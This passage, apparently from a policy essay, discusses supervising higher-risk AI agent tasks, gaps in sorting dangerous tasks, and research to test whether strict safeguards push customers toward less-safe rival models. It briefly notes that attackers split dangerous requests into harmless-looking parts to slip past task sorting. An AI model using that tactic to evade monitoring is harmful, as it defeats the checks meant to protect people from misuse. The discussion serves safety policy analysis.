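Some of these tasks are easy to recognise. An AI agent that changes a bank's main database needs closer supervision than one that edits a holiday itinerary. Companies can also route dangerous steps through a few closely monitored agents, much as they let only a few employees move money out of the company's account. Customers might pay for extra checks on such tasks, since they would bear much of the loss if something went wrong.

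This works only if the developer can find the dangerous tasks. If its sorting system misses a fifth of them, even perfect checks on the rest leave a fifth of the danger in place. Attackers will also try to split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. The approach doesn't help when the safest option is to delay the whole model or protect it from theft, because those costs don't depend on the task.

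### Evidence on whether strict rules backfire

Researchers could test the competition argument by measuring how many customers leave after a developer delays a model or adds a strict filter, where they go and whether they come back. They could study GPT-6.1's missed release, for example, or the biology restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. The argument would be weak for measures of that size if most of the affected customers waited or used an older model from the same company, and much stronger if they moved to a model with fewer safeguards.

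Researchers would also need to know how much more dangerous the rival models are. An independent body could run the same misuse and control tests on every leading model and publish the results. It could also estimate marginal risk by checking how often people get equally useful help from another model after one refuses their request.

Developers may also respond to each other's safeguards. If rivals copy a successful filter, as they might once one company has shown that it can be cheap, that company's spending also lowers the risk from its rivals. Records of when each company added, weakened or dropped a safeguard would show how often this happens, especially if companies had to explain each change.

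Researchers could study the effects of the EU's enforcement powers by examining whether companies strengthen their safeguards for European customers only or for everyone, and whether they release models later in Europe than elsewhere. The AI Office's first decisions on what counts as "acceptable" would also show whether it lets companies cite cost. Much of the evidence will be in developers' confidential reports to the office, so researchers would need the office to publish at least its reasons.
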